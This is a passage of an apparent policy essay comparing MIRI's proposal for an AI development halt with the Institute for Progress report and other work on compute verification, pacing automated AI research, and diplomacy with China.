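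The closest match to the Off Switch is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (June 2025). It proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above an agreed size, using technical limits on chips, records that trace them, and a regulator with authority over both. Like MIRI's plan, it depends on political will, international cooperation, and safeguards that mature in time. The paper came out a month after the agenda, which left very little time to write it in response. However, MIRI had already published the idea of a standby capacity to halt in January 2024, so the two may not be wholly independent.

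*The Law of Stop*, a law paper from September 2026, examines the legal means of stopping AI systems already in use, a subject MIRI has left largely open. It recommends several independent ways to stop a system, with fallbacks that don't rely on AI. Barnett and Scher had asked for similar redundancy in shutting down data centres. But the paper takes its examples from the events of 2026, including an Anthropic model that returned to use in stages, ending with worldwide access on 1 July, after the company trained a new classifier to block some requests.

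### The Institute for Progress: the same research for another purpose

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, wants much of the same research as MIRI but doubts that AI development should slow down. Its report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026) assesses the open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for the tools to "pace" automated AI research. The letter prompted the report, which doesn't mention MIRI.

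Fist and colleagues find some evidence for the letter's claim that companies are close to automating AI research. In a simple forecast by METR, AI would do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Fist and colleagues are less sure that such automation would speed up progress or cause serious harm. Anthropic's measurements suggested that its newest models were improving faster than the earlier trend, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

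In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post on the economics newsletter Noahpinion, Fist, Khan and colleagues also write that they "aren't certain" the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, partly because governments might regulate badly. Slower AI could mean slower economic growth and later cures for diseases. But if governments don't prepare and the risks turn out to be real, a frightened public might demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres.

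Their compromise is a conditional form of pacing. Experts would set thresholds for dangerous automated research in advance. One might be an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. If AI crossed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move researchers and chips away from the riskiest research. Companies could use those researchers and chips to spread existing AI more widely and build new applications, or to make further automation safer, through research on alignment or stronger defences against cyberattacks and pandemics.

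Fist and colleagues say that AI might still improve much faster than today under this policy. A year of successful pacing could therefore violate MIRI's draft agreement many times. They also leave the hardest part to a government agency, which they want to write the guidelines, and offer their own thresholds only as illustrations. They acknowledge that if progress is exponential, policymakers may have little time to decide.

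### What it recommends on verification

Six of the report's 23 recommendations are about verification. Fist and colleagues warn that without better technology, governments could enforce an agreement only through large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns, so pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing". MIRI's draft accepts shutdowns as a fallback, so the technology that would help the Institute for Progress avoid a pause would also help MIRI enforce one.

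They propose an AI Verification Consortium led by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing AI. The consortium would set deadlines, pay research teams and give them hardware to experiment on. A single rack-sized AI system can cost over $3 million, and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions.

The consortium would also run competitions with small prizes for solving well-defined problems, such as identifying an AI workload from power and temperature readings that the owner had tried to falsify. Fist and colleagues cite ZPrize, a contest that awarded more than $4 million for faster cryptographic proofs. Average speeds rose 2.3-fold to 11.3-fold, depending on the category.

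In a larger contest, teams would receive real AI clusters and make mock agreements about how to use them, such as running only inference. A team could win a prize by cheating without being caught, or by proving that another team had cheated. Each cluster would use less than one megawatt, enough for at most about 1,400 H100s. A cluster that size could exceed MIRI's upper limit on training in a little over eight days, so the contest would test violations on the scale that matters for a Halt. It would also provide some of the outside attacks on verification systems that RAND's researchers have called for.

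The other recommendations are a pilot data centre with every verification tool installed, research programmes at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Science Foundation, and better intelligence on foreign chips. The precedent for the DARPA programme is Project Vela, which developed ways to check compliance with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests.

Fist and colleagues admit that no contest can imitate the best efforts of a major government. They also say American leadership might make other countries trust the technology less, but they think speed matters more than international support. Putting speed first is reasonable for rules among American companies, but it is worse for a Halt, because China would also have to trust the results.

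### What it recommends on diplomacy

Two recommendations are about diplomacy. The first is that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to work out shared guidelines for automated research and to discuss which verification tools each country might accept. American and Chinese companies already signed the same voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The second is that the ten members of an international network of AI institutes work with countries outside it, including China. Neither recommendation would limit AI development, but both would fit into the early stages of MIRI's path to an agreement.

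Other proposals in the report could make an agreement harder to reach. Fist and colleagues estimate that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China and leads by about eight months. They want tighter export controls, which they think could raise the compute advantage to well over a hundredfold and, with other measures, extend the lead to more than two years. A president could use the extra time for a pause, as MIRI has suggested, and the sales records used for the controls would help build a chip register. But China might reasonably doubt the purpose of a dialogue with a country trying to increase its compute advantage tenfold. They also call for more power plants and data centres, which would leave more chips to monitor if there were a Halt.

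Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more positive. He wrote in *Import AI 468* (2026) that the recommendations would give countries "more moves they can make on the gameboard". MIRI makes a similar case for an Off Switch.

### How many people, and how much money?

According to the Institute for Progress, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, by some optimistic measures. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have 5,000 technical staff, about 100 times as many.

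MIRI's own team is small. Four of its members, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, wrote the 2026 version of the draft agreement. MIRI was still looking for a team lead when it launched the agenda. The team's earlier work included comments on proposed American rules and guidance. One proposal, which the government issued in September 2024 and never finalised, would have required companies to report on advanced models and large computing clusters.

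Since the agenda came out, the team has published its assessment of 35 measures, the draft agreement and Scher's paper on verifying research restrictions. Two of these address starred questions that outsiders have mostly avoided.

Most of the available dollar figures are requests or estimates, and none measures current spending on verification. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and the America First Policy Institute has recommended $50–100 million. Either sum would pay for all of CAISI's work, including its tests of AI models. The National Science Foundation has set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for new research organisations, and Fist and colleagues suggest that some of them could work on verification. RAND estimates that a small data centre secure enough to protect model weights from leading states would cost $37–50 million to build.

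The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has already tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without showing Google the questions or seeing the model's weights, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The test used confidential computing in a protected part of Google's computers, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

This is a small version of the neutral data centre that Oxford's researchers proposed. But the protected computers belonged to Google, which a rival government would probably not accept. The test also covered a model's answers, whereas under a Halt inspectors would also need to establish what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

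### Why does verification attract more groups than research limits?

The best explanation is that verification is useful under many policies, while a plan for a permanent ban on superintelligence is useful mainly to people who want such a ban. Companies could use verification to let outsiders test a confidential model, or to show one another that they had left dangerous virology data out of training. The United States wants to know where exported chips are.

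If usefulness explains the difference, the parts of research control that have other uses should also attract support, and they do. Fist and colleagues want to protect AI companies' discoveries from foreign spies because that would help preserve the American lead, but they don't propose making any research illegal.

Verification also gives researchers a clearer target. A prize committee can measure how often a classifier recognises a disguised training run, but no comparable test shows whether an idea would "materially advance" the world towards superintelligence. Having a clearer target doesn't make verification easier to put into practice, though. MIRI's team gave its highest readiness grade to tracking key researchers and its lowest to several ways of controlling chips.

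Money is a weaker explanation, because verification research needs more of it than legal research does. Fist and colleagues say that verification is too far from commercial use for industry to develop alone, and that much of the equipment is too expensive for a university laboratory. A legal scholar could study research bans without any equipment. Funders may still prefer verification, but probably because it is useful and uncontroversial.

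Political difficulty probably matters a good deal. Fist and colleagues recommend only policies that wouldn't slow the spread of existing AI, would do little harm if the risks proved small, and wouldn't create a regulator that is easy to misuse. Building test clusters meets those conditions, but giving officials the power to forbid research would fail at least the last. Even Scher and colleagues support research restrictions reluctantly. A think tank can also recommend better verification without calling for a halt to AI development.

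The field's history is another reason. Researchers were proposing ways to verify AI training by 2023, and many people in the field know one another. Fist and colleagues, for example, thank Mauricio Baker, the lead author of RAND's verification paper, for his comments. A newcomer to verification can find collaborators and a list of unsolved problems, while someone who wants to study research limits has little to start from except MIRI's work. As a result, most detailed thinking about those limits comes from people who already want a halt, and few outsiders have tested whether their proposals would work.
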